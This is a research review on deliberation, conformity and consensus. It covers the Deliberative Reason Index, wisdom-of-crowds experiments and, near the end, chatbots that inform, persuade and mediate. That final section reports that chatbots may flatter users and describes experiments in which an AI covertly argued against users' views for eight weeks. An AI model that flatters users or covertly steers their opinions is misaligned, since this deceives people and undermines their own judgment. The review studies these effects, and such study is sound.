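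Simulations can show that discussion can create cycles, but not how often it does. List and colleagues report a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation on all 13 issues, and note that several researchers consider cycles rare in practice. Because every issue in these polls already had a winner, deliberation could not produce one where none existed, but it did change which option won on eight issues.

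### Whether people's reasons match their preferences

People's rankings of options don't show their reasons. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue that after good deliberation, people should favour similar options if they have similar values and beliefs, and different options if they don't. They call this intersubjective rationality.

They tested the idea on the Bloomfield Track jury, in which 12 people discussed the road for four days in 2000. Before and after, each juror sorted 42 statements by how much they agreed with each one, and ranked five options that ranged from sealing the road to closing it. One statement was that erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs. For each of the 66 pairs of jurors, the researchers calculated how closely their sortings matched and how closely their rankings matched. Before the discussion, the two measures were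 almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12), so jurors who saw the issue alike were no more likely to rank the options alike. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.75.

Opposing campaigns had spread two claims, that the track was ruining the reef and that local people needed it for access. At the start, every juror responded favourably to both when free to rate each statement separately. The discussion discredited both claims, and by the end every juror rejected them. Jurors who had believed both had felt torn between the reef and the residents, and many had wanted to upgrade the track as a compromise. The jury now worried more that the track would open the rainforest to development, and seven of the 12 favoured closing it. At the start, no option had been the first choice of more than four jurors.

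The jurors' basic commitments to the environment and the local community changed little, but the average correlation between two jurors' rankings rose from 0.13 to 0.72. The average correlation for the statements, which cover both values and beliefs, rose only from 0.45 to 0.52. The jurors' policy attitudes converged mainly because their factual beliefs changed, as happened to the two citizens in the car-free city example. Their rankings were already fairly orderly before the discussion, when nine of the 12 fitted the line from most to least access, and ten fitted it afterwards.

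### The Deliberative Reason Index

In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) developed this test into a score that they could apply to many forums. They calculate it in four steps.

1. Each person rates about 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a small number of options, usually fewer than ten.
2. For each pair of people, the researchers calculate x, the correlation between their ratings, and y, the correlation between their rankings.
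3. They measure how far the pair is from perfect consistency, where x and y are equal: distance = |x − y| / √2.
4. They combine the distances for all the pairs that include a given person, and then combine the results for everyone in the group. Shorter distances give a higher score, and a random pattern gives a score of about 0.

Four invented pairs show what the index rewards.

| Pair | Agreement on considerations (x) | Agreement on options (y) | Distance |
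|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agree on neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Similar reasons, different choices | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.71 |
| Different reasons, similar choices | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 |

People who disagree about everything can therefore get a perfect score, as long as their preferences differ about as much as their reasons do. The Bloomfield jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, and scores rose in 16 of 19 forums. In a Swedish study, the score rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in the control group.

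The score rose most when participants had first worked on building the group, for instance by writing their own rules for the discussion. This helped especially with complex issues. Without such preparation, expecting to influence a policy decision directly could hinder reasoning on a complex issue. The power to decide, which many organisers of citizens' assemblies want, may therefore make it harder for members to understand one another.

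The index gives a group a lower score when its members agree for different reasons. This is one weakness of the index as a measure of good reasoning, because such agreements can be valuable. A gay activist and a fundamentalist Christian who backed the same HIV policy for different reasons would lower their group's score. Niemeyer and Dryzek accept this because they think agreements without shared reasons are fragile.

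The score can also rise merely because people come to favour the same option. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should lower the score, since preferences would move closer together but considerations would not. That is true of a pair whose agreement on the two is already equal. But the average pair in the Bloomfield jury started at 0.45 on considerations and 0.13 on options, and they report that many of their forums began with a similar imbalance. If two such people had conformed until their agreement on options also reached 0.45, their distance from equal agreement on the two would have fallen from 0.23 to zero. The researchers' better evidence against conformity is that pairs who still disagreed on both measures also became more consistent, which pressure to agree would not explain.

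### How much a shared line demands

In *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, Ottonelli and Porello (2012) accept that deliberation may make people's rankings more single-peaked. They object to the usual explanation, in which people first agree on what issue is at stake, then on where each option lies on a scale for that issue, and finally each rank the options by distance from their own favourite.

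List and colleagues illustrate this process with energy policy. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. People who weigh cost against the environment can then arrange themselves along a line from coal to gas to wind. Ottonelli and Porello point out that this requires everyone to mean the same thing by "clean" and "cheap", agree on the facts about each fuel, and accept that cleaner options always cost more. If wind turns out to be cheaper than gas, someone who cares only about cost may rank coal first, wind second and gas last, which doesn't fit the line.

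Ottonelli and Porello also think a shared scale leaves too little room for pluralism, which includes differences in how people understand an issue as well as in which options they prefer. A libertarian, a conservative and a feminist who emphasises differences between the sexes may all appeal to gender equality but mean different things by it. They might still support the same quota for women, each for their own reasons. Agreement on an answer can therefore require less than agreement on what is at stake. A single scale also turns values that are merely different, such as fairness and productivity, into opposites. It also lets the majority dismiss as irrational anyone whose ranking doesn't fit, when that person may just understand the words differently.

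The work of List and colleagues suggests one reply. Majority voting can benefit even if not everyone agrees on a scale, because every increase in the share of people whose rankings fit the same line makes a cycle less likely. People's rankings may also fit the same line even if they think about the issue differently, for instance because they follow politicians whose own views fit it, so single-peaked rankings are poor evidence of shared understanding.

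Dryzek and Niemeyer's broader concept offers a better reply on pluralism, because recognising someone's values as legitimate doesn't require a common scale or vocabulary. The two sides in Colorado never agreed on whether AIDS was a moral issue, and their written agreement allowed for different moral perspectives. Dryzek and Niemeyer add that any meta-consensus can remain provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello consider this insufficient, because different people hold different world views at the same time rather than merely replacing one shared view with another. Their objection is strong against a single agreed scale but much weaker against mutual recognition.

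### A stable winner in a divided city

Suppose the city with the proposed car ban can close the centre to cars every day, close it only on Sundays, or leave it open. Of its voters, 49% favour closing it every day, 49% favour leaving it open and 2% favour closing it only on Sundays. Everyone treats Sunday closure as the middle option, so all the rankings fit one line and proximity is 1. Sunday closure beats each alternative by 51% to 49%. The result doesn't depend on the order in which the options are put to a vote, and nobody can get a better result by voting against their real preferences.

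The city's decision is stable, even though 98% of its voters would have preferred something else and they are almost as divided as they could be. The rankings also don't show how much each person minds. A shopkeeper who expects Sunday closure to ruin her has the same vote against it as a driver who would find it slightly inconvenient.

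## How to tell agreement reached by good reasons from conformity

When the members of a group end up agreeing, some may have been persuaded by a good argument while others went along with the rest. On a moral question, researchers can't tell from the final answers who was persuaded and who conformed. If the question is factual, they can at least check whether the people who changed their minds moved closer to the truth.

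### Lines, borders and murders

In a 1951 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them about a third of the time. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people conformed less when they answered anonymously, but many still conformed.

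*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of influence. Under normative influence, people go along with a group to fit in, and may privately disagree. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence. A tourist who follows a crowd towards the station exit is conforming, but she is also behaving sensibly if the crowd knows the way.

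In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) removed most of the normative influence. They put 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles and paid them for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, students saw either the average estimate of their group of 12, every group member's estimate, or nothing. When they saw other people's estimates, their own moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate.

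A simple identity helps to explain the result:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their guesses

Suppose the true answer is 12 and three people guess 4, 9 and 14. They see one another's guesses and change them to 7, 9 and 11. The average is still 9, so the group is as wrong as before. The individuals' average squared error has dropped from 25.7 to 11.7. But the truth now lies outside the range of their guesses, and someone who consulted all three would be misled by how closely they agree.

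### When exchanging answers helps

Becker argues that this experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's average. He, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a larger one in which 1,040 people, in networks of 40, estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Each person saw the average guess of the people they were connected to and could revise their own guess twice. Another 320 people revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

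In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43% and the error of the group's average by 10%. The average did not improve significantly among people who revised alone. People whose first guesses were more accurate tended to change them less, so they moved the others' guesses towards the truth.

In other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The standard deviation fell by 42%, almost exactly as much, but the average did not reliably improve because it followed the central person's guess. When that guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Anyone who measured only the spread would have judged the two kinds of network equally successful.

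*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls this concentration of influence the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets and found that the effect of this concentration also depends on people's initial guesses.

Discussion can help more than an exchange of numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event to guess eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions, and afterwards everyone guessed all eight again. The average of four groups' joint answers had 49% less error than the average first guess of 1,400 people. On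 the questions nobody had discussed, a second guess improved the crowd's average by less than 3%.

The groups' answers were also more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first guesses, including rules that gave confident members more weight. In a later laboratory experiment, 100 participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. People may flatter themselves in such reports, but the groups' greater accuracy suggests that they did more than average their guesses or follow a leader.

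### Why copied votes count for less

Condorcet's jury theorem shows why it matters whether people judge independently. If voters' errors are independent and each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right.

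| How they vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Everyone judges independently | 98% |
| Five people judge independently, and each of the others copies one of them, forming five camps of about 20 | 68% |
| One person judges, and 100 copy | 60% |

If 100 people copy one person, the vote is 101 to 0, but it is no stronger evidence than that one person's opinion. Likewise, if the same source persuaded them all, such as a misleading newspaper article, their votes provide little more evidence than that source did.

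Discussion makes people's judgments less independent, but it can also make them more accurate. Five independent people who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If talking leads them to a joint answer that is right 75% of the time, discussion has made the group more accurate. Keeping some groups apart helps. Navajas and colleagues found that the average of five people from five different discussion groups was more accurate than the average first guess of the whole auditorium.

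### Moral questions have no answer key

People also conform when they judge right and wrong. In 2013, Payel Kundu and Denise Cummins used Asch's method with moral dilemmas. Participants found normally acceptable actions less acceptable when the researchers' confederates objected to them, and normally unacceptable actions more acceptable when the confederates approved. Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets later found that people conformed to majorities who refused to sacrifice one person to save several, but not to majorities who accepted the sacrifice. If people had simply followed the majority, both majorities should have had the same effect.

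Moral discussion can also lead to agreement without a planted majority. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) had groups of three discuss how acceptable various actions were and try to agree on a rating. Groups often succeeded when they contained people with extreme views but low confidence, and one person who was confident in a moderate view. The researchers call these moderates "confident grays" and think they mediated between the others.

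In Becker's networks, people who held firm tended to be right, so their influence made the group more accurate. But nobody can check whether a confident moderate is right about a moral question. The others may have settled on her rating because she had good reasons for it, or because it was halfway between theirs.

Agreement may also be easier to reach than people think. *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020) found that people who only imagined discussing a moral issue underestimated how often pairs who discussed it face to face would agree. Either good arguments or politeness could explain this.

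In 2022, Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami reported experiments in which groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas alone, then together, then alone again. The groups' joint judgments were more utilitarian than the private judgments their members made before and after, so the joint judgments overstated how far the members had changed their minds. The researchers suggest that deciding together made it less stressful to approve of breaking a moral rule.

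### Private answers

The simplest way to check for conformity is to ask people for their views in private after the discussion. If they return to their old views, they were probably only going along with the group. Deliberative Polls ask for views this way, and Luskin and colleagues found that opinions within the polls' small groups moved only slightly closer together.

In *Change for the Better*, Neblo describes a study that collected both group decisions and private answers. In 1995, 270 students at six American universities discussed affirmative action, gay people serving in the military, and a flat tax in 54 groups of five, without a moderator. Each group had to reach a decision on every issue. The students also gave their own views about five weeks before and five weeks after the discussion.

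On affirmative action, 35 groups chose the position that race and gender are sometimes legitimate considerations as long as merit matters most. Beforehand, 41 students had held that view, and 92 held it when they answered privately five weeks later. The number who thought affirmative action was always wrong fell from 113 to 68. Many students had sincerely changed their minds, but the variance of their answers did not change significantly, so their views had not converged. The variance did fall on the question of gay people in the military.

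A private answer can still reflect conformity. The students in Lorenz's experiment sat alone and were paid only for accuracy, yet they moved towards one another's guesses without hearing any reasons. On two of Neblo's three issues, students' private answers leaned towards their group's decision, even after he adjusted for their earlier answers and for the views of groupmates they respected. He suggests that they accepted the decision because the process had been fair. That motive is respectable, but it doesn't mean they were persuaded that the decision was right.

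### Answers weeks later

If agreement lasts after a group has parted, momentary pressure is unlikely to explain it. A survey taken five weeks later, like Neblo's, is therefore more informative than one taken as participants leave. But the students in each of Neblo's groups lived in the same residence and saw one another throughout those weeks, so any pressure to agree may have lasted too. Researchers would learn more from groups of strangers who never meet again.

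Conformity can have lasting effects even among strangers. Becker notes that people who outwardly go along with a group may later adopt its view because they want their beliefs to match what they have said.

Agreement that fades may still have rested on good reasons. Most of the changes of opinion in Dallas faded, as the effects of persuasive articles do. People forget sound arguments as well as unsound ones, and they go back to friends and news sources that repeat the arguments they heard before.

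### Arguments or headcount

People who are persuaded by reasons should move towards the side with better arguments, even when it is outnumbered, while people who conform should move towards the larger side. The two are hard to tell apart, because in a group with eight supporters and four opponents of a policy, the supporters will probably also make about twice as many arguments.

In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) studied transcripts from an online Deliberative Poll held before the 2004 US primaries, in which 264 people in 15 groups discussed issues such as Iraq and free trade. Coders recorded whom each statement addressed and how well the speaker justified it. Speakers gave some justification in 89% of statements addressed to a particular person and 69% of those addressed to the whole group.

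Westwood then counted the justified statements that each participant received from more liberal and more conservative members. Each statement from a more liberal member was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale, on all four issues. Each statement from a more conservative member was associated with a smaller shift of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction, on three of the four. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion, and a person's initial distance from the group's median predicted them on only two issues.

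This fits the idea that people respond to reasons, but it is not strong evidence for it. Westwood counted only justified statements, so he can't show that they worked better than unjustified ones. A person with many liberal groupmates will also tend to hear more liberal arguments, so the count partly reflects how many liberals are in the group. And the member who starts out most conservative can hear only from people to her left, and would probably give a less extreme answer the second time even without the discussion.

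Goyal and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They analysed 6,232 statements from a 2021 event at which 617 people from 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and ranked-choice voting. A language model rated how far each statement supported the proposal (from 0 to 2), how well the speaker justified it, and how new the point was (both from 1 to 5). They averaged the ratings for each group and proposal, and compared these averages with the group's change of opinion on a scale from 0 to 10.

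With novelty at its average, their model gives

shift in opinion for each extra point of support = 1.60 + 0.47 × (justification − average justification)

A group whose statements were half a point more supportive moved 0.8 points further in favour when justification was average, and about 1.0 points further when justification was one point above average. The novelty of the statements made no detectable difference. The pattern was similar among people who said nothing about the proposal, which makes it less likely that speakers were only announcing changes they had already made.

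Justification strengthened the link, but the amount of support people voiced was still by far the best predictor. That could reflect conformity, or the fact that a proposal with better arguments attracts more supportive statements. The model also gave high justification scores to statements with examples or anecdotes, and a vivid story can be convincing without being a good reason. The result for novelty is also uncertain, because an effect almost as large as the one for justification is within the margin of error. The event had no control group, and the briefing could have changed both what people said and what they thought.

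Whose opinions people follow can also help distinguish agreement reached by good reasons from conformity. In Neblo's study, students' final views on affirmative action and gay people in the military were closely related to those of groupmates whose opinions they respected, and more so after better discussions. Friends' views had no such effect. But on the flat tax, which few students understood, people with dominant personalities had more influence over the group's decision and members of racial minorities had less. When people lack relevant knowledge, they may be swayed by a forceful manner instead.

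An experiment could separate the effect of arguments from the effect of numbers by giving some groups a large majority with weak arguments and others a small minority with strong ones, then checking which way people moved. Researchers would have to rate the arguments in advance, so that the outcome didn't influence the ratings.

### The same place from different starts

A more demanding test compares several groups that never meet. Suppose three equal-sized groups start with average opinions of 3, 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a variance of 1 within each group. The members of each group might come to agree perfectly with one another while the averages stay at 3, 5 and 7. Or they might still disagree as much as before, but all three averages end up near 6.

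| | Group averages | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Each group agrees internally | 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| All groups end near 6 | 5.8, 6, 6.2 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

When there is perfect agreement within each room, a person's final opinion depends entirely on which group she joined, as conformity would predict, even though an observer in any one room would find this outcome more impressive. The groups converge with each other only in the outcome near 6. Pressure within separate rooms can't easily explain that, because nobody in the group that started at 3 knew what the group that started at 7 thought. The groups also didn't split the difference, which would have put them all at 5.

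Something other than good reasons could still have brought the three groups to 6. If they all read the same briefing and it favoured that answer, they could have converged on it even if its arguments were bad. Giving each group a briefing by a different author would help rule this out. The same news or the same persuasive expert could have a similar effect. Some of the original distance between the groups may also have been survey error, and that part would shrink without anyone changing their mind.

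Opposing groups can pass this test on factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and others in which social influence made people's answers more accurate and less polarized despite their political biases. Democrats and Republicans in that study exchanged estimates only within their own parties, so their answers moved closer together without either party hearing from the other.

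But groups can fail the test and still be learning. Among the 5,180 people at the public event, guesses moved closer together within groups and became more accurate, even though the groups' averages moved further apart. Each group had only a minute, and may have used whichever good idea its members happened to think of.

Neblo's results on affirmative action, a moral question, are a partial success. Of his 54 groups, 42 reached a decision that differed from their members' median view beforehand, and most of those groups reached the same decision. But he put at least one liberal and one conservative in every group, so the groups did not start very far apart, and they all chose from the same four options.

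### Whether agreement would be evidence of moral truth

Suppose people with different starting points and different briefings followed the better arguments to the same moral view, and held it in private and over time. By Bayes' rule, their agreement would be evidence of a moral truth only if it were more likely when there is such a truth than when there isn't. It might be about as likely either way, because human beings have a great deal in common.

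People can make the same error independently. Before seeing anyone else's guesses, Lorenz's students typically guessed too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. Discussion may then strengthen such a bias. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) points out that social influence can concentrate a crowd's answers around a biased value, so that people seem to agree on something far from the truth. We can check an estimate of the length of the Swiss–Italian border against a map, but we have nothing comparable for checking a moral judgment.

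Shared psychology could produce moral agreement. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) predicted that arguments about harm and fairness would win over both liberals and conservatives. If they do, it may be because they appeal to concerns nearly everyone has. Someone who believes in moral truth can say that people share these concerns because harm really is bad, while a sceptic can attribute both the concerns and the resulting agreement to evolution or upbringing. The agreement alone doesn't favour either explanation.

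People in distant countries may also agree because they inherited the same religious or philosophical ideas. Language models trained on much the same text may agree for a similar reason.

Condorcet's theorem doesn't settle whether agreement comes from good reasons or conformity, because it assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Researchers can check this assumption against known answers to factual questions, but to check it for moral questions they would already have to know which answers are right. This circularity led Michael Smith to give up his argument from convergence.

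*Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* (McAuliffe and McCullough, 2019) argues that the philosopher Joshua May is too generous to the claim that moral disagreement undermines moral knowledge, because people differ in how well they reason. By the same reasoning, agreement should carry more weight among people who avoid contradictions and get the relevant facts right. Researchers can check both without deciding the moral question. But two people can meet that standard and still start from different premises, as Smith's two philosophers did.

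In *The Dark Side of Morality*, Arvan argues that people create moral truths by negotiating compromises, and that treating them as discoveries contributes to polarization. On this view, agreement is part of what makes a moral claim true, and a moderate who brokers a compromise helps create moral truths. How people came to agree would still matter, because someone who gives way out of fear of the others has not negotiated.

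## What changes when AI supplies the information or runs the discussion

A chatbot can supply information and answer questions at any hour, but its users usually talk to it alone. In a Deliberative Poll, they would also talk with people who disagree with them.

### Sixty-five proposals and six chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the way a Deliberative Poll does. The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10. A random three-quarters then discussed that topic with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, while the rest talked to a chatbot about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. After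 about ten minutes, everyone rated the proposals again.

Average opinion tended to move in the same directions as in the polls, but the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. The association with the polls was significant for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), but was absent among people who had talked about travel.

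| Average change, in points | Deliberative Polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, political questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Standard deviation, questions about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

If the standard deviation starts at 3 points, a rise of 0.11 increases the variance by about 7%, and a fall of 0.13 reduces it by about 8%.

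The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. The increase in spread did not differ significantly from the change among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07), so chance or retaking the survey could explain it. The figures for the polls also include any change that would have happened without deliberation, and in Meta's 2023 forum the control group's answers moved closer together too. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot doesn't reproduce the convergence seen in these polls, but only weak evidence that it makes people's views diverge.

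Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may be responsible, since chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear and political opponents don't, but they did not test this. Flattery alone would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, yet the changes within each party resembled those in the polls. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives another reason to doubt this explanation. In that experiment, researchers told some chatbots to strengthen people's views and others to weaken them. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it.

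People may also have disagreed more because they understood the proposals better, as A and B did in one version of the car-free city example. If so, the spread should have grown most on the unfamiliar questions about chatbots, but it grew about equally on both sets of questions. Researchers could test the flattery explanation directly by randomly assigning people to more and less flattering versions of the same model.

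### A chatbot that claims to belong to a party

People can instruct a chatbot to play an opponent. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position. Each then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to present itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with them.

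The researchers compared each group with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Before the conversation, participants felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, mostly by making them feel warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly by making them feel colder towards their own.

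People hardly changed their positions on the issue, but they did change their view of how far apart the parties were. The agreeable opponent reduced the perceived gap by 9.6 points, about a fifth of its original size. But a chatbot told to play an agreeable Republican provides no evidence about what Republicans think, so the new perception wasn't necessarily more accurate.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered again, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. But people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party was 3.9 points further from their own position.

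### How far AI can move people

Chatbots have larger effects when they try to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat, while the debaters raised it by about 8.

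Everyone who discussed a given policy heard arguments for the same side, so the experiment could have moved them all by the same amount. The results suggest that people who began less favourable moved further, at least relative to how far a human persuader would have moved them. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of initial support and 3.7 points among people three-quarters of the way up, so it narrowed the gap between two such people by 5 points more than a human persuader would have. Some of this may be because people who already agreed had less room to move on the scale.

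The AI also won over 48% of the people who had initially opposed its position, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Chatbots can also persuade people of either side. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments during recent elections in which chatbots were randomly assigned a side to argue. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that a six-minute conversation moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and that the chatbots were particularly effective with voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. A chatbot campaigning for either candidate could therefore narrow the gap between the two camps.

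A chatbot can bring opposing camps together more reliably by arguing against whatever each person believes. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 do this with 3,681 Americans, half on immigration and half on what schools teach. People moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards their opponents' position, which would narrow the gap between the camps by 5 to 8 points if both moved equally. A single generic message worked about as well as a tailored one or a conversation. Most versions did not make people respect their opponents more.

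This resembles the way a good Deliberative Poll lets people hear the side of the argument they have missed. But here each person heard only an advocate for the other side, so the chatbot would have argued against their opinion whether it was well-founded or mistaken.

Chatbots change people's views much less by arguing covertly during ordinary use than by openly trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, these participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If supporters and opponents of the policy both moved by the smaller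 amount, the eight weeks brought them about 0.07 standard deviations closer together.

The comparison suggests that the main limit on AI persuasion is people's attention. Participants in persuasion experiments are paid to discuss a policy, while people who use chatbots at home can choose to talk about something else. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

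### AI as a mediator

An AI system can also work between people who disagree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which helps small groups find a statement they can all accept. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
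2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, and the members vote again.

Each question takes about 15 minutes. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to human mediators' statements.

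The system chooses statements for their expected approval, so a statement that everyone accepts may only be vague. The stronger evidence is that groups were less divided on the issues themselves afterwards. In a representative British sample, different groups' positions also converged on certain topics. This partly tests whether groups that never meet reach the same view, but the same system wrote the statements for every group, so any slant in its writing could have shifted them all in the same direction.

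The system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of participants who held them, and its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. The designers can also change the voting rule to favour minorities further, so they, rather than the participants, decide how much a dissenting opinion counts.

Later work has raised two difficulties, one about the aim of AI-run discussion and one about who takes part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the theory of Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, because he did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help to run it, especially if they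 were sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, agreement among participants is weaker evidence of agreement among the public.

Mediation also requires people to read, write and come back for another round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would allow millions to take part, but only if the representatives disagree and change their minds roughly as people do.

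### When the participants are language models

So far, groups of language models reach full agreement more often than the people they simulate, at least on a logic puzzle. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) examined 100 human groups that had discussed which cards to turn over to test a rule. It replaced each person with an AI agent that started from that person's initial answer, then had the agents discuss the puzzle. In the 45 groups in which every human had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI agents, or 96% when the model reasoned at length before answering.

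The agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the agents that reasoned at length still agreed in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

It is unclear whether the same happens with moral questions. Shao also recreated a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents changed their initial opinions less than the students had. The discussion involved only 20 students in five groups, so this only weakly suggests that the error can go in either direction.

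*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) studied larger groups on contested subjects, including euthanasia, veganism and bitcoin. Twenty copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each began for, against or neutral, and exchanged messages with their neighbours in a network for 80 rounds. Disagreement usually shrank to almost nothing. Predictions based on the agents' starting positions, which assumed that they averaged one another's opinions, were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing among the three positions. The agents tended to end up in favour of veganism and against bitcoin, even when most had started on the other side.

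These networks would pass the test of reaching the same place from different starts, but shared training is a simpler explanation for this than good arguments. Every agent was a copy of the same model and had the same leanings from its training.

Variety among the models seems to help. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discuss factual questions, such as how many disks were in a jar. Discussion made their joint answers more accurate than the average of their separate ones, but groups of copies of one model gained nothing from it.

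### Could AI shrink the circumstances of politics?

In what Waldron calls the circumstances of politics, people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. AI won't remove that need, but someone might hope it will reduce the disagreement enough that fewer people have to live with decisions they oppose.

AI could change people's opinions in three ways. It could correct their factual errors, which removes, for good reasons, any disagreement that rested on those errors. It could move everyone in the same direction, which leaves most of the disagreement in place. Or it could draw everyone towards one source's view, which reduces disagreement whether the source is right or wrong.

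### Correcting errors

The best evidence that AI can correct errors comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In one experiment, a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered their confidence by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that such conversations also reduce belief in theories about very recent events, including the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

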